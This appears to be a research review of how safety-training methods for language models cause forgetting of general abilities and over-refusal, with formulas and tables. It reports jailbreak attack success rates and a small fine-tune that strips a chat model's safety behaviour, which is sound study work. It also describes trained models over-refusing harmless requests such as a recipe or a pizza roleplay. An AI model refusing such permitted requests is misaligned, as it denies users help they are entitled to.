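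A full reset is wasteful when a long answer contains one bad sentence, so *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) proposes going back only to where the problem starts and replacing that part. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) uses one token to mark the type of violation and another to specify how far to go back. An operator can then make the model stricter about some types of harm than others.

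### Between reasoning steps: safety markers

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so they can make safety judgements at more points. In *Reasoning-to-Defend*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) taught ordinary chat models to reason in steps and to end each step with [SAFE], [UNSAFE] or [RETHINK]. The software hides unsafe reasoning and answers from the user.

The training examples came from a version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with 70 billion parameters. It worked through harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful ones from AdvBench, and a guard model then helped to label each step. The loss has two parts. One is the ordinary next-token loss on the reasoning and the answer. The other compares the probability of the correct marker, *p*₊, with that of its opposite, *p*₋:

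−log σ(log *p*₊ − log *p*₋) = −log [*p*₊/(*p*₊ + *p*₋)].

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the correct marker is three times as likely as its opposite, the loss is −log 0.75, or about 0.29. This part of the loss directly adjusts only the relative probability of the two marker tokens, so it probably causes less forgetting than the rest of the loss, although it still changes weights that the model uses for everything else.

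The other part changes the model much more, since it turns a model that answers directly into one that imitates DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. A user would notice this even if the safety markers stayed hidden.

Training made the students much more resistant to PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt. On the 100 harmful prompts of JailbreakBench, PAIR's success rate fell from 52% to 1% against Llama 3, from 52% to 4% against the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna-v1.5, and from 40% to 11% against Mistral. The rate against the DeepSeek teacher was 17%, so all six students ended up more resistant to the attack than the model they had imitated. Zhu and colleagues also used XSTest to look for over-refusal and reported no loss of performance on general tests.

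In *Thinking Twice Makes Large Language Models Safer and More Helpful*, Mou, Luo and colleagues also train models to reflect on safety as they reason. They first observed that guiding a base model through such reflection, even before this training, defended it against jailbreaks and didn't make its answers worse. The first of their method's two stages is a warm-up that teaches the style of reasoning.

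### After a draft: Answer-Then-Check

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shares Self-Guard's premise that harm is easier to spot in an answer than in a question. In its Answer-Then-Check method, the model first summarizes the answer it would give, then checks the summary against a set of safety policies, and finally writes either an answer or a refusal. The user sees only this last part.

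Their dataset has 80,426 examples, about ten times as many as the two Self-Guard training sets that Wang and colleagues described in full. Of these, 35,175 are harmful requests and 45,251 are harmless ones, and most requests in both groups are in the style of a jailbreak. The harmless jailbreaks are meant to stop the model from treating every odd prompt as an attack.

The basic method is supervised fine-tuning on these examples. To draft answers to the harmful requests, Cao and colleagues used Dolphin, a model whose developers had left refusals out of its training data. The chat model therefore learns to summarise harmful answers before it refuses to give them. A reinforcement learning variant addresses this by rewarding the model for a safe summary as well as a safe final answer.

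Cao and colleagues also made an "adaptive" version, because the extra steps slow the model down on ordinary questions. They added 1,000 general examples with direct answers, a little over 1% of the data, and the model learned to skip the summary and check when it didn't need them. This suggests that a small amount of replay can restore a habit lost during safety training. The added examples restored speed and format, but they don't show whether the content of the answers stayed the same.

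They report that the method defended better than 13 others, with low over-refusal, and that the models kept their ability on MMLU, MATH500 (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). The MMLU result needs some caution, because the raw training data included 1,000 questions from MMLU's auxiliary training set, chosen because models tended to refuse them. Training on these questions could help preserve performance on that kind of exam in particular, even though they aren't the test questions.

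They also found that 500 examples worked almost as well as the full set. If that holds for other models, a developer worried that a large dataset would cause forgetting could use a small one.

The training deliberately changed one kind of conversation. For requests about self-harm, Cao and colleagues replaced refusals with supportive answers in 524 training examples.

*Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) also emphasizes checking. It defines safety through a function that takes a set of rules, a prompt and an answer, and returns 1 if the answer follows the rules and 0 if it doesn't. It contrasts this with the prevailing approach, which only tries to make safe answers more likely.

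### Which methods tested conversation?

The table separates tests of whether the model answers correctly from tests of how it replies to users. Most tests in the second group count refusals, so a model that had become curt or preachy could still do well on them. MT-Bench comes closest to measuring conversation quality, but it produces a single grade and doesn't compare the model's tone before and after training.

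| Method | When it judges | Test scores | Tests of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal tokens (Jain and colleagues) | Before the answer | Average of 61.56% without tags, 61.99% with them | Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts: 17.2% without tags, 16.4% with them |
| Red flag tokens (Xhonneux and colleagues) | At any point in the answer | MMLU and ARC close to the original, in charts only | Whether replies to 159 harmless prompts begin reasonably, in charts only |
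| Reset tokens (Zhang and colleagues) | At any point in the answer | None | MT-Bench without and with resets: Llama 6.68 and 7.12, Gemma 5.20 and 4.96 |
| Reasoning-to-Defend (Zhu and colleagues) | After each reasoning step | General tests, with no reported loss | Refusals on XSTest |
| Answer-Then-Check (Cao and colleagues) | After a hidden draft | MMLU, MATH500 and HumanEval, with ability reportedly maintained | Over-refusal, reportedly low |
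| Self-Guard | After the full answer | Four tests within 1% of the original | Refusals of harmless prompts from XSTest and Alpaca |

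## Why would learning a safety label change the rest of the model?

A chat model has no separate weights for the tag [harmful], so a training step that makes the tag more likely after a phishing guide can also change how the model writes a recipe. The size of that change depends on how similarly the model processes the two texts.

We can work this out for a single matrix *W*, which turns an input vector *k* into an output *Wk*. Suppose the phishing guide reaches the matrix as the vector *k*₁, and the tag would become more likely if the output moved in the direction *u*. A training step then adds η*uk*₁ᵀ to *W*, where η is the learning rate. The recipe reaches the same matrix as *k*₂, and its output now moves too, by

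η(*k*₁ · *k*₂)*u*.

If the two vectors are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the recipe's output doesn't change. If they point in similar directions, much of the change intended for the phishing guide's output also affects the recipe's. Researchers call this interference. It can be helpful, but the safety training does nothing to ensure that it is.

### What a weight change costs

Let *L* be the chat loss, meaning the average next-token loss on ordinary conversations, and let θ be all the model's weights in one long list. Safety training changes the weights by *d*. For a small change, the new chat loss is roughly

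*L*(θ + *d*) ≈ *L*(θ) + *g*ᵀ*d* + ½*d*ᵀ*Hd*.

Here *g* is the slope of the chat loss at the original weights, and *H* is its curvature, a matrix that describes how quickly the slope changes in each direction. If chat training had reached a minimum of the chat loss, *g* would be close to zero, so the middle term would be negligible and the rise in chat loss would be about ½*d*ᵀ*Hd*. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) used this argument for neural networks in general, and researchers have since applied it to language models.

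Take a model with only two weights and let *H* = diag(4, 0.1), which means that the chat loss curves steeply along the first weight and gently along the second. Suppose that the safety gain is simply the sum of the two weight changes. Changing both weights by 0.1 costs ½(4 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.1²) = 0.0205. The same formula gives the other rows:

| Weight change *d* | Safety gain | Distance moved | Rise in chat loss |
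|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.0205 |
| (0, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.082 |

Changing only the second weight gives the same safety gain with about a tenth of the forgetting, even though the weights move further. Doubling both changes doubles the gain but quadruples the forgetting.

Ordinary training would take the expensive route. The safety gain rises equally fast along both weights, so each training step changes them equally. Only the chat loss distinguishes the two weights, and plain safety training never consults it. (Most of the remedies bring that information back in one way or another.)

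Safety training doesn't move the weights in a random direction, because the model recognises a phishing guide using the same understanding of language that it needs for every ordinary answer. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* treats *d* as if its direction were random. In a space with billions of dimensions, one for each weight, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to any particular steep one, so a real model's size should help less than that assumption implies.

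The formula is an approximation. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) gives the two terms the formula omits, one for any remaining slope in the loss and an error term that grows with the cube of the distance moved. The slope term could matter for a chat model, because its last stage of training may have optimized something other than next-token loss. This term can also be negative, in which case a little safety training would lower the chat loss.

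*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on language models with 60 million weights, fine-tuned on computer code. The formula usually predicted more damage than was observed. Its predictions were close when the fine-tuning learning rate was low, but overestimated the damage more as the rate rose, so we should read ½*d*ᵀ*Hd* as a rough ceiling.

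### Do sharper models forget more?

If the formula is roughly right, the same weight change should do more damage to a model whose loss curves steeply (a sharp loss landscape) than to one whose loss is nearly flat.

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this with a task very close to a safety tag, labeling statements about demographic groups as toxic or not toxic. In separate runs, they trained the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 without chat training on a set of questions and then on the labeling task, using 2,261 examples and 100 updates each time. After the model learned to label toxicity, its score on school science questions fell by 0.1 percentage points, and its score on multiple-choice commonsense questions did not fall. Its score on a set of yes-or-no questions fell by 9.3 points to 51.8%, barely better than guessing.

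The reverse order did more damage. When the model learned the toxicity label first, later training on the question sets lowered its labelling accuracy by 4 to 38 points. A developer who adds a built-in safety classifier and then fine-tunes the model for customer service may therefore damage the classifier.

Ung and colleagues found that training on the toxicity task or a test of social bias left the model at a point where the loss curved more sharply than it did after training on the question sets. Across their tasks, the curvature after the first round of training predicted how much of that task the model would later forget, with an *R*² of 0.85. (*R*² is the share of the variation that a fitted line or curve accounts for.) But they compared only six tasks, and they didn't measure the curvature of the chat loss, which is the curvature that matters for a built-in classifier.

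Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, reported a similar link from weaker evidence. After they trained Llama 2 on the Alpaca instructions, it scored 40.5% on MMLU. Further training on a set of reasoning problems reduced this to 33.5%, while training on text simplification reduced it to 23.3%. Average sharpness across their three measures rose from 74.6 to 76.1 and 78.5, respectively. With only three models, the two quantities could easily line up by chance. Li and colleagues also measured sharpness after the further training, whereas the formula depends on the curvature before it.

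The best evidence comes from Watts and colleagues, because they varied the sharpness directly. They pretrained one set of models normally and another with a method that favors flat regions of the loss, then fine-tuned both until they had learned the new task equally well. After fine-tuning on computer code, the pretraining loss rose by 0.5 in a normal model with 60 million weights and by 0.1 in its flatter counterpart. A short phase of the same method reduced forgetting by 31% in a model with a billion weights fine-tuned on mathematics, but it didn't help when the new material was about music.

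They also found that normally trained models became more fragile the more text they were pre-trained on. Self-Guard's reassuring scores come from Vicuna and LLaMA-2-Chat, which are now old models. Developers have since trained models of the same size on far more text, and the same 500 updates might degrade those models more.

### Does forgetting follow the change in the model's answers?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. The best predictor they found was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on prompts from the new task.

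Take the earlier example of a model that opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly". If training shifts this to 60% and 40%, the divergence at the first word is

0.5 log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.02.

A shift to 90% and 10% gives 0.51. This measure puts the original model's probabilities first, so it heavily penalizes making the original's common outputs rare, unlike the red flag method's penalty on harmless conversations.

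Much of the evidence comes from a small image network. Shenfeld and colleagues trained it to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even image. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and checked how well it still recognised clothing. Over hundreds of runs, a curve based on KL divergence fitted the forgetting with an *R*² of 0.96, compared with 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of how far the weights had moved.

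Distance predicted forgetting poorly, which fits the two-weight example, where the longer move did less harm to the old task. It is harder to explain why one of the other measures, at 0.58, also failed, because it weighted each change by an estimate of its importance to the old task, which is similar to ½*d*ᵀ*Hd*. The formula holds only for small changes, and the changes in many of these runs may have been too large.

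An experiment supports the claim that KL divergence itself matters. The network had originally learned to spread its guesses over all five even digits. Training it to answer "0" for every even image satisfies the task but makes it stop guessing the other four. Shenfeld and colleagues instead calculated the correct labels that stayed closest to the network's own guesses and trained on those. This caused less forgetting than any other method they tried, including reinforcement learning, in which the network produces answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward.

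They also studied Qwen 2.5, a chat model with 3 billion weights, as it learned mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. Training it with reinforcement learning left its older abilities nearly intact, while training it to imitate written answers weakened them. For the language models, KL divergence predicted forgetting with an *R*² of 0.71.

The science answers that the model imitated came from GPT-4o. In another run, Shenfeld and colleagues had the model write its own answers and trained it only on the correct ones. This is also imitation, but it preserved the old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning did. The source of the training answers therefore seems to matter more than whether the model learns from rewards or by imitation.

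Other researchers have found a looser connection between KL divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also starts from the view that KL divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting. It finds more damage to the model's internal circuits after imitation than after reinforcement learning.

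*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested whether a model forgets less if it first rewrites the training documents in its own words. Rewriting sometimes helped, but when Llama 3.1 learned from biomedical documents, its instruction-following score stayed at 85.3% with the original texts and fell to 75.3% with its own versions. A rewritten document still isn't something the model would have said unprompted, so this doesn't quite test the claim about authorship.

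There is also a gap in the logic. Shenfeld and colleagues measure divergence on the new task, but forgetting concerns the old ones, and they say they have no mechanism that connects the two. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound that uses the old task instead. If *B* is the range of possible scores, *T* the length of the answer in tokens and *K* the average divergence per token on the old task, performance there can change by at most

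*B*√(*TK*/2).

With scores from 0 to 1 and answers of 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 per token limits the change to 0.1. At 0.01 per token, the limit is 1, which is the full range of the scores and so no limit at all. The paper adds that controlling the divergence on new prompts protects old abilities only if the new prompts are sufficiently similar to the old ones. A developer who checks a safety-trained model only on harmful questions could therefore miss a large change in how it answers harmless ones.

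### Is the old ability gone, or only hidden?

A model may fail a test and still hold the knowledge it needs to pass, so these lower scores may not mean that knowledge was lost. Li and colleagues' lowest MMLU score, 23.3%, is about what a model would get by guessing among four options. Training on text simplification may have erased everything the model knew about law and physics, or the model may just have stopped treating the test items as questions to answer.

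Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used invented people to distinguish between the two possibilities. They taught a model the birthdays, employers and other details of 100,000 such people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new ones. Within 150 updates, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

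To find out whether the facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Retraining couldn't have taught the model the birthdays of people left out of it, yet accuracy returned to nearly 100%. Even after the long training on new individuals, the same procedure restored accuracy to 96%. They conclude that the model had lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply what it knew to the task, and call this spurious forgetting. The first 150 updates changed the weights in nearly the same space as the original question training had, which suggests that these updates were undoing that training.

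The same pattern appeared in safety behaviour. Training LLaMA-2-Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an obedient agent reduced its safety score on a set of harmful requests from 100% to zero. Then training it on ten harmful requests paired with the original model's refusals brought the score back to about 99%.

"Spurious" may be too reassuring a word for this. If the model complies with harmful requests today, users aren't protected by the fact that ten examples could repair it. But whether an ability is hidden or erased matters to a developer, because a hidden one takes much less training to restore.

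*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) explains how facts can become hidden through the same interference as in the phishing and recipe example. If all the new answers come from one small part of the vocabulary, the early training steps push in a common direction. Prompts of a similar form share part of their input vectors, so the old facts all move that way too. The old facts keep their positions relative to each other, but the new answers now outscore the right ones. Smaller changes specific to each fact build up more slowly and cause the lasting loss.

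Palit and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2, an open model with a billion weights, by teaching it facts about invented people. Its recall of older facts collapsed, then recovered as it learned the new ones, even though the training never included the older facts. After that, recall slowly declined. When the new facts were about real products, whose type hints at the manufacturer, recall of the older facts did not recover on its own. The researchers then removed a single direction from the change training had made to each weight matrix, which restored most of the older facts. They studied only one pretrained model, and they caution that recovery on its own is probably weaker with real data.

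A related explanation is that the model infers the wrong task from the prompt. After a lot of training on one kind of exercise, it may respond to other prompts as if they were that exercise, even though it could still do what the user wants. Palit and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kotha and others on this idea. In that work, a different prompt restored capabilities that a model had seemed to lose, so the weights that held them must have survived.

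The skills that a model learns last may be the easiest to lose. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, training the 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 on invented news reports cut its mathematics score from 49.9% to 24.5%, below the 27.4% it scored before chat training. Its score on knowledge questions fell much less, from 42.9% to 38.3%. Refusals and tone also come from the later stages of training, so a test of knowledge might be the last to show such damage.

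### What to expect from a short tag

Suppose a developer trains a model to add [harmful] or [harmless] after its own answers and leaves the answers unchanged. If the model gives the correct tag a probability *p*, training pushes up the tag's score in proportion to 1 − *p*. The push is 0.5 when *p* is 0.5 and only 0.01 when *p* is 0.99, so a tag that the model learns easily should need only a small weight change. The curvature formula then gives some reason to expect little forgetting, because the forgetting it predicts falls with the square of that change. Borderline cases would keep the push going for longer, and a much larger dataset might too.

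RL's Razor is harder to apply. The unchanged answer adds nothing to the KL divergence, but the original model would have stopped where the trained one writes its tag. If the trained model gives the end-of-answer marker a probability of one in a million at that point, the divergence rises by log 1,000,000, or about 13.8. Rewriting a 200-token answer would add the same amount if the average divergence were 0.07 per token. By this measure, a tag that users never see would count as much as a mild rewrite of the whole answer. I doubt that the tag does as much harm, and Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test a fixed ending of this kind. An instruction to add the tag, like the one in Self-Guard's system prompt, would reduce the divergence, because the original model would sometimes obey it.

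Palit and colleagues' account gives more cause for concern. With only two possible tags, the training answers are about as concentrated as they can be, and the preceding text is a strong clue to which tag is right, as the products were to their manufacturers. The common push could therefore persist. If it does, we would expect the model to produce stray tags or start classifying a text when the user wanted a summary. How far this spreads depends on how much the end of an answer resembles other points in a conversation, which none of these studies measured.

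If the model infers its task from the prompt, the damage could be largely limited to prompts that contain the tagging instruction. A developer could check this by running the same tests with and without the instruction. But Wang and colleagues wanted the model to keep tagging even without the instruction, and a habit like that is more likely to show up in other conversations.

### What to expect from another model's answers

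Training on whole answers by another model should cause more forgetting than training on an easy tag, according to nearly every explanation. The other model's choice of words is never fully predictable, so the weight updates don't shrink as they do for the tag. Every token can also add to the KL divergence. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) argues formally that if forgetting grows with KL divergence, a teacher whose answers differ from the model's own causes additional forgetting, even when the model succeeds at the new task equally often.

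Self-Guard trains on 447 harmless answers from Alpaca, and Reasoning-to-Defend goes much further by training chat models to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Based on RL's Razor, we would expect Reasoning-to-Defend to cause substantial forgetting, yet Zhu and colleagues reported no loss on general tests. That result counts against a simple version of the rule, unless the models lost abilities that the tests didn't cover.

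Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that the model could keep its knowledge but take on the other model's manner, including the length of its answers, its warnings and when it refuses. Training on a few of the original model's own answers might then restore the old manner. If a short round of this training also restored it on prompts that weren't included, the developer would know that the safety training had hidden the old manner rather than erased it.

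## Does more safety data mean more forgetting?

Adding safety examples usually makes a model refuse more harmless requests. Its test scores may hold steady or collapse, depending largely on what else is in the training data. The July 2024 warning about Self-Guard mentioned only "large datasets", but enlarging a dataset can change several things at once. A developer who goes from 1,000 safety examples to 10,000 will normally also train for more updates. If the amount of general data stays the same, safety examples take up a larger share of the mixture. The extra 9,000 examples may cover new kinds of harm or just repeat the old ones.

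### The study that the warning cites

Elesedy and colleagues based their warning on work by Luo and colleagues, who trained models on five tasks unrelated to harm, in a fixed order. The models learned to rewrite text in simpler words, then reply to someone describing an emotional experience, write a question that a passage answers, explain how two sentences relate, and finally write headlines containing required words.

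The nine models included four sizes of BLOOMZ, and LLaMA and Alpaca with 7 billion weights each. BLOOMZ and Alpaca had already been through instruction tuning, while LLaMA had not. Luo and colleagues trained three times through 100,000 examples, in batches of 32 for the larger models. That is about 9,400 updates if 100,000 is the total for all five tasks, or five times as many if each task had 100,000. Self-Guard used about 500 updates, at half the learning rate or less.

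To measure forgetting, they compared each test score before training, *R*₀, with the score after each task, *Rₘ*:

FG = (100%/*N*) Σ (*R*₀ − *Rₘ*)/*R*₀, summed over *m* = 1, …, *N*.

Here *N* is the number of tasks, and the result is then averaged over the tests in a category. If a score falls from 40 to 36 after the first of five tasks and stays there, FG is 10%. If the score falls by the same amount only after the last task, FG is 2%, even though the final score is the same.

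| Model | Knowledge before | Knowledge after | FG, knowledge | FG, reasoning | FG, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 1.1 billion | 27.2% | 23.8% | 9.5% | 6.7% | 18.0% |
| BLOOMZ, 7.1 billion | 33.1% | 25.6% | 18.4% | 13.6% | 26.8% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 37.3% | 24.1% | 34.6% | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 39.3% | 29.9% | 18.1% | 7.6% | 10.3% |

The knowledge test is MMLU, where guessing scores about 25%. Larger BLOOMZ models seem to forget more, but the smallest one started barely above guessing, so its score had little room to fall. Luo and colleagues also suggest this explanation.

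LLaMA's knowledge score fell by about 35% over the whole sequence. Its FG is almost the same, so nearly all of the loss must have come early. Later tasks could hardly have lowered a score already at the level of guessing. Alpaca lost much less, which suggests that earlier instruction tuning protects a model. However, BLOOMZ lost more than its untuned counterpart, BLOOM.

Luo and colleagues never varied the number of examples per task. Scores tended to fall as the sequence of tasks went on, but each new task brought more examples, more updates and a new kind of answer at the same time, so the study doesn't show that dataset size in particular caused the decline. It is good evidence that thousands of updates on narrow tasks can ruin a model's general knowledge. They also found that mixing in 10,000 general instructions, a form of replay, prevented part of the loss.

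### A scaling law for forgetting

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) is a better guide to the effect of longer training. Kalajdzievski looked for a formula linking forgetting to the number of weights trained and the number of updates. He fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2-Chat on either OpenOrca, a set of instructions answered by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or recent news articles. Each run lasted 260 updates and used LoRA adapters, whose rank he varied from 8 to 256.

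He measures forgetting against the original model's predictions rather than correct answers. The original model predicts the next token throughout a set of Wikipedia articles, and the score depends on how much probability the fine-tuned model gives to those predictions. It is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is that probability, so a higher score means more forgetting. The score starts above zero because even the original model isn't certain of its own predictions.

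He chose this measure because a model's answers can change a lot while its accuracy stays about the same. After 200 updates on OpenOrca, the model's accuracy on hard school science questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave the same answer as the original model just 67.2% of the time. It got some questions right that the original had missed, and missed others that the original had got right. Self-Guard's answers could have changed in a similar way even though its leaderboard scores held steady.

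With *P* for the number of weights trained and *N* for the number of updates, forgetting followed the formula

*F* = *S* − *C*[(*a*/*P*)ᵘ + (*b*/*N*)ᵛ]ʷ.

The other letters are constants fitted to the data. For OpenOrca they are roughly *S* = 0.99, *C* = 0.0035, *a* = 388,000, *b* = 23.6, *u* = 0.035, *v* = 0.147 and *w* = 7.69. When *P* or *N* grows, the bracket shrinks and forgetting rises towards *S*, but each doubling adds less than the one before. Putting in some values gives:

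| Weights trained | Forgetting after 100 updates | Forgetting after 200 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million (rank 8) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 640 million (rank 256) | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 6.5 billion (full fine-tuning) | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Doubling the updates at rank 8 causes about as much forgetting as training 32 times as many weights. The full fine-tuning row lies far outside the range of the original runs, but Kalajdzievski tested the formula on full fine-tuning and several other methods, and it accounted for 87% of the variation in forgetting.

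He also found that within the original OpenOrca runs, forgetting depended mostly on how well the model had learned the new material. For every 0.1 drop in the loss on OpenOrca, forgetting rose by about 0.17, whatever the rank. Stopping early or training fewer weights reduced forgetting only by leaving the model worse at the new task. If harm labels behaved the same way, forgetting would level off once the model had learned to tag correctly, and further labels would cause little more forgetting. But this simpler rule explained only 19% of the variation with the other training methods.

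The model also forgot some of its refusals. The original refused 32 of 50 harmful instructions. The model refused 24 after training on the news articles and only 16 after training on OpenOrca, although neither dataset was meant to change what it refused.

We can't tell from the formula whether more examples or more updates cause the forgetting. Kalajdzievski used each example once, in batches of 32, so the number of examples was always 32 times the number of updates. His longest run was also about half as long as Self-Guard's training. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) extends this kind of law to full fine-tuning with replay.

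### Adding refusals to general training

In 2023, researchers ran the first experiments that varied the safety data itself, training models to refuse rather than to write tags. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca. They took questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, turned them into instructions and had GPT-3.5 write safe replies, most of them refusals. They then trained LLaMA on each mixture with a small LoRA adapter.

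Without safety examples, the model answered malicious instructions unsafely in 44 of the 50 cases that Bianchi and colleagues checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. The scores for each number of examples appear only in charts, but with 500 examples, the model averaged 1.22 on malicious instructions, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very toxic).

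General ability barely moved:

| Safety examples | Share of the mixture | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.2% | 34.8% | 79.7% | 30.2% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 76.9% | 34.2% | 79.7% | 31.2% |
| 300 | 1.5% | 77.2% | 34.6% | 79.7% | 31.8% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 77.1% | 34.8% | 79.5% | 34.2% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 77.2% | 35.2% | 79.3% | 30.8% |
| 1,500 | 7.0% | 77.3% | 34.6% | 79.8% | 33.5% |
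| 2,000 | 9.1% | 77.1% | 34.6% | 79.3% | 33.0% |

None of the four scores shows a trend. The first three columns cover yes-or-no questions, elementary science and everyday physical reasoning. AlpacaEval is the share of answers a judge model preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

Over-refusal did rise. On 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", the model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded with exaggerated caution more than half the time. A developer who looked only at the table would have missed this. Bianchi and colleagues stopped at 2,000 examples, and they are sure that with enough additional examples the other scores would suffer too.

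For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers trained six versions of the model with the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples but different amounts of safety data: 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 100,000 examples. Separate scoring models rated the answers for safety and helpfulness. As the safety data increased, average safety improved a great deal and the least safe answers gradually disappeared, while average helpfulness stayed constant. The researchers suggest that the model had enough helpfulness data to prevent a decline.

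False refusals rose on two sets of harmless prompts. On the ordinary helpfulness prompts, the rate rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. On 210 prompts chosen because they sound dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe, the rate rose from 15% to 27%.

An average can also hide an abrupt change in a particular conversation. Meta's researchers asked each version to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. The version trained on 50% of the safety data played along and scored 0.81 for helpfulness, while the version trained on all of it declined to discuss pizza "in a professional setting" and scored 0.04.

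At the highest dose, *Llama 2* used fifty times as many safety examples as Bianchi and colleagues, but the share of the mixture was nearly the same, at about 10%. Over-refusal was no worse, so the share may matter more than the number. This comparison is only suggestive, because the prompts, models and methods of counting refusals all differed.

Both experiments started from models without chat training, as did the work on refusal and reset tokens, so there was no finished chat model to damage.

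### The share of safety data

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, did start from finished chat models, and they used full fine-tuning. They trained each model on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers, either alone or mixed with 12,000 general examples from OpenOrca. The number of safety examples stayed the same, so only the general data changed. (Attack success here is on a test called WildJailbreak.)

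| Model | MMLU: original | MMLU: safety data only | MMLU: mixture | Attack success: original | Attack success: safety data only | Attack success: mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 54.5% | 9.3% | 63.4% | 18.3% | 0.05% | 15.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 70.4% | 67.2% | 68.8% | 40.1% | 0.05% | 16.3% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 56.8% | 6.3% | 55.5% | 56.7% | 0% | 29.4% |

The mixture has four times as many examples as the safety data alone, but it caused far less forgetting. Mou and colleagues found that it also changed the weights of Llama and Qwen much more. When they varied the general data between 4,000 and 20,000 examples, more of it protected general ability better but weakened the defence against jailbreaks.

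The two scores below 10% probably reflect refusals to answer rather than the loss of most of the models' knowledge. Random guessing would score 25%, so these models must often have failed to choose an answer. Mou and colleagues examined the outputs and found that the models often refused harmless instructions. Llama's programming score also fell only from 68.6% to 66.3%, which would be strange if the training had erased what it knew. The model seems to have treated exam questions as attacks after training on thousands of examples in which the right response was always a safe answer to an attack.

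Smaller experiments gave similar results. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tried 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples and found reasoning ability stable at every size. Without harmless examples, the models refused up to 54.7% of harmless requests. Adding 100 harmless examples sharply reduced these refusals, but the attack success rate rose from 1.3–2.0% to 4.0–7.3%.

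*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (October 2026) described a mistake of this kind in the training of a billion-parameter Brazilian-Portuguese model. The developers increased the harmful prompts from 50 to 465, which gave them 1,539 refusal examples, but left the amount of general data unchanged. The general share of the mixture dropped from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the old proportion fixed most of it.

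They then ran a more controlled test, varying the share of general data while keeping the refusals and 280 helpful examples fixed. Over-refusal on 184 prompts was 9.2% with a general share of 10%, 5.4% at 30%, 14.1% at 40%, 21.2% at 50% and 9.2% at 60%. These numbers should fall steadily if the share controlled over-refusal, but they don't. Each comes from a single training run, so much of the variation may be luck. Raising the general share from 10% to 60% also more than doubled the training set, from about 2,000 examples to 4,500, and presumably the number of updates too.

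I still trust the broad result from Mou and colleagues because the differences are very large. A mixture with no general data is dangerous for some models. But a developer has to test whether 30% is better than 50%.

### Examples or updates?

Most dose experiments give every mixture the same number of passes, so more examples also mean more updates. The increase is small in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, where the largest dose adds only a tenth to the training. It is large in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), which trained a small Qwen chat model on 100 to 63,094 preference pairs (two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better). The paper states that it measures "practical scaling", not the effect of data quantity at a constant amount of computation.

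Keeping the share of safety data fixed doesn't solve this. *SafeCoT* (2025), a method for models that read both images and text, used between 100 and 2,030 unsafe examples and matched each set with an equal number of general ones. Safety data therefore always made up half the mix, but training on the larger sets would still have taken more updates unless the smaller sets were repeated more times.

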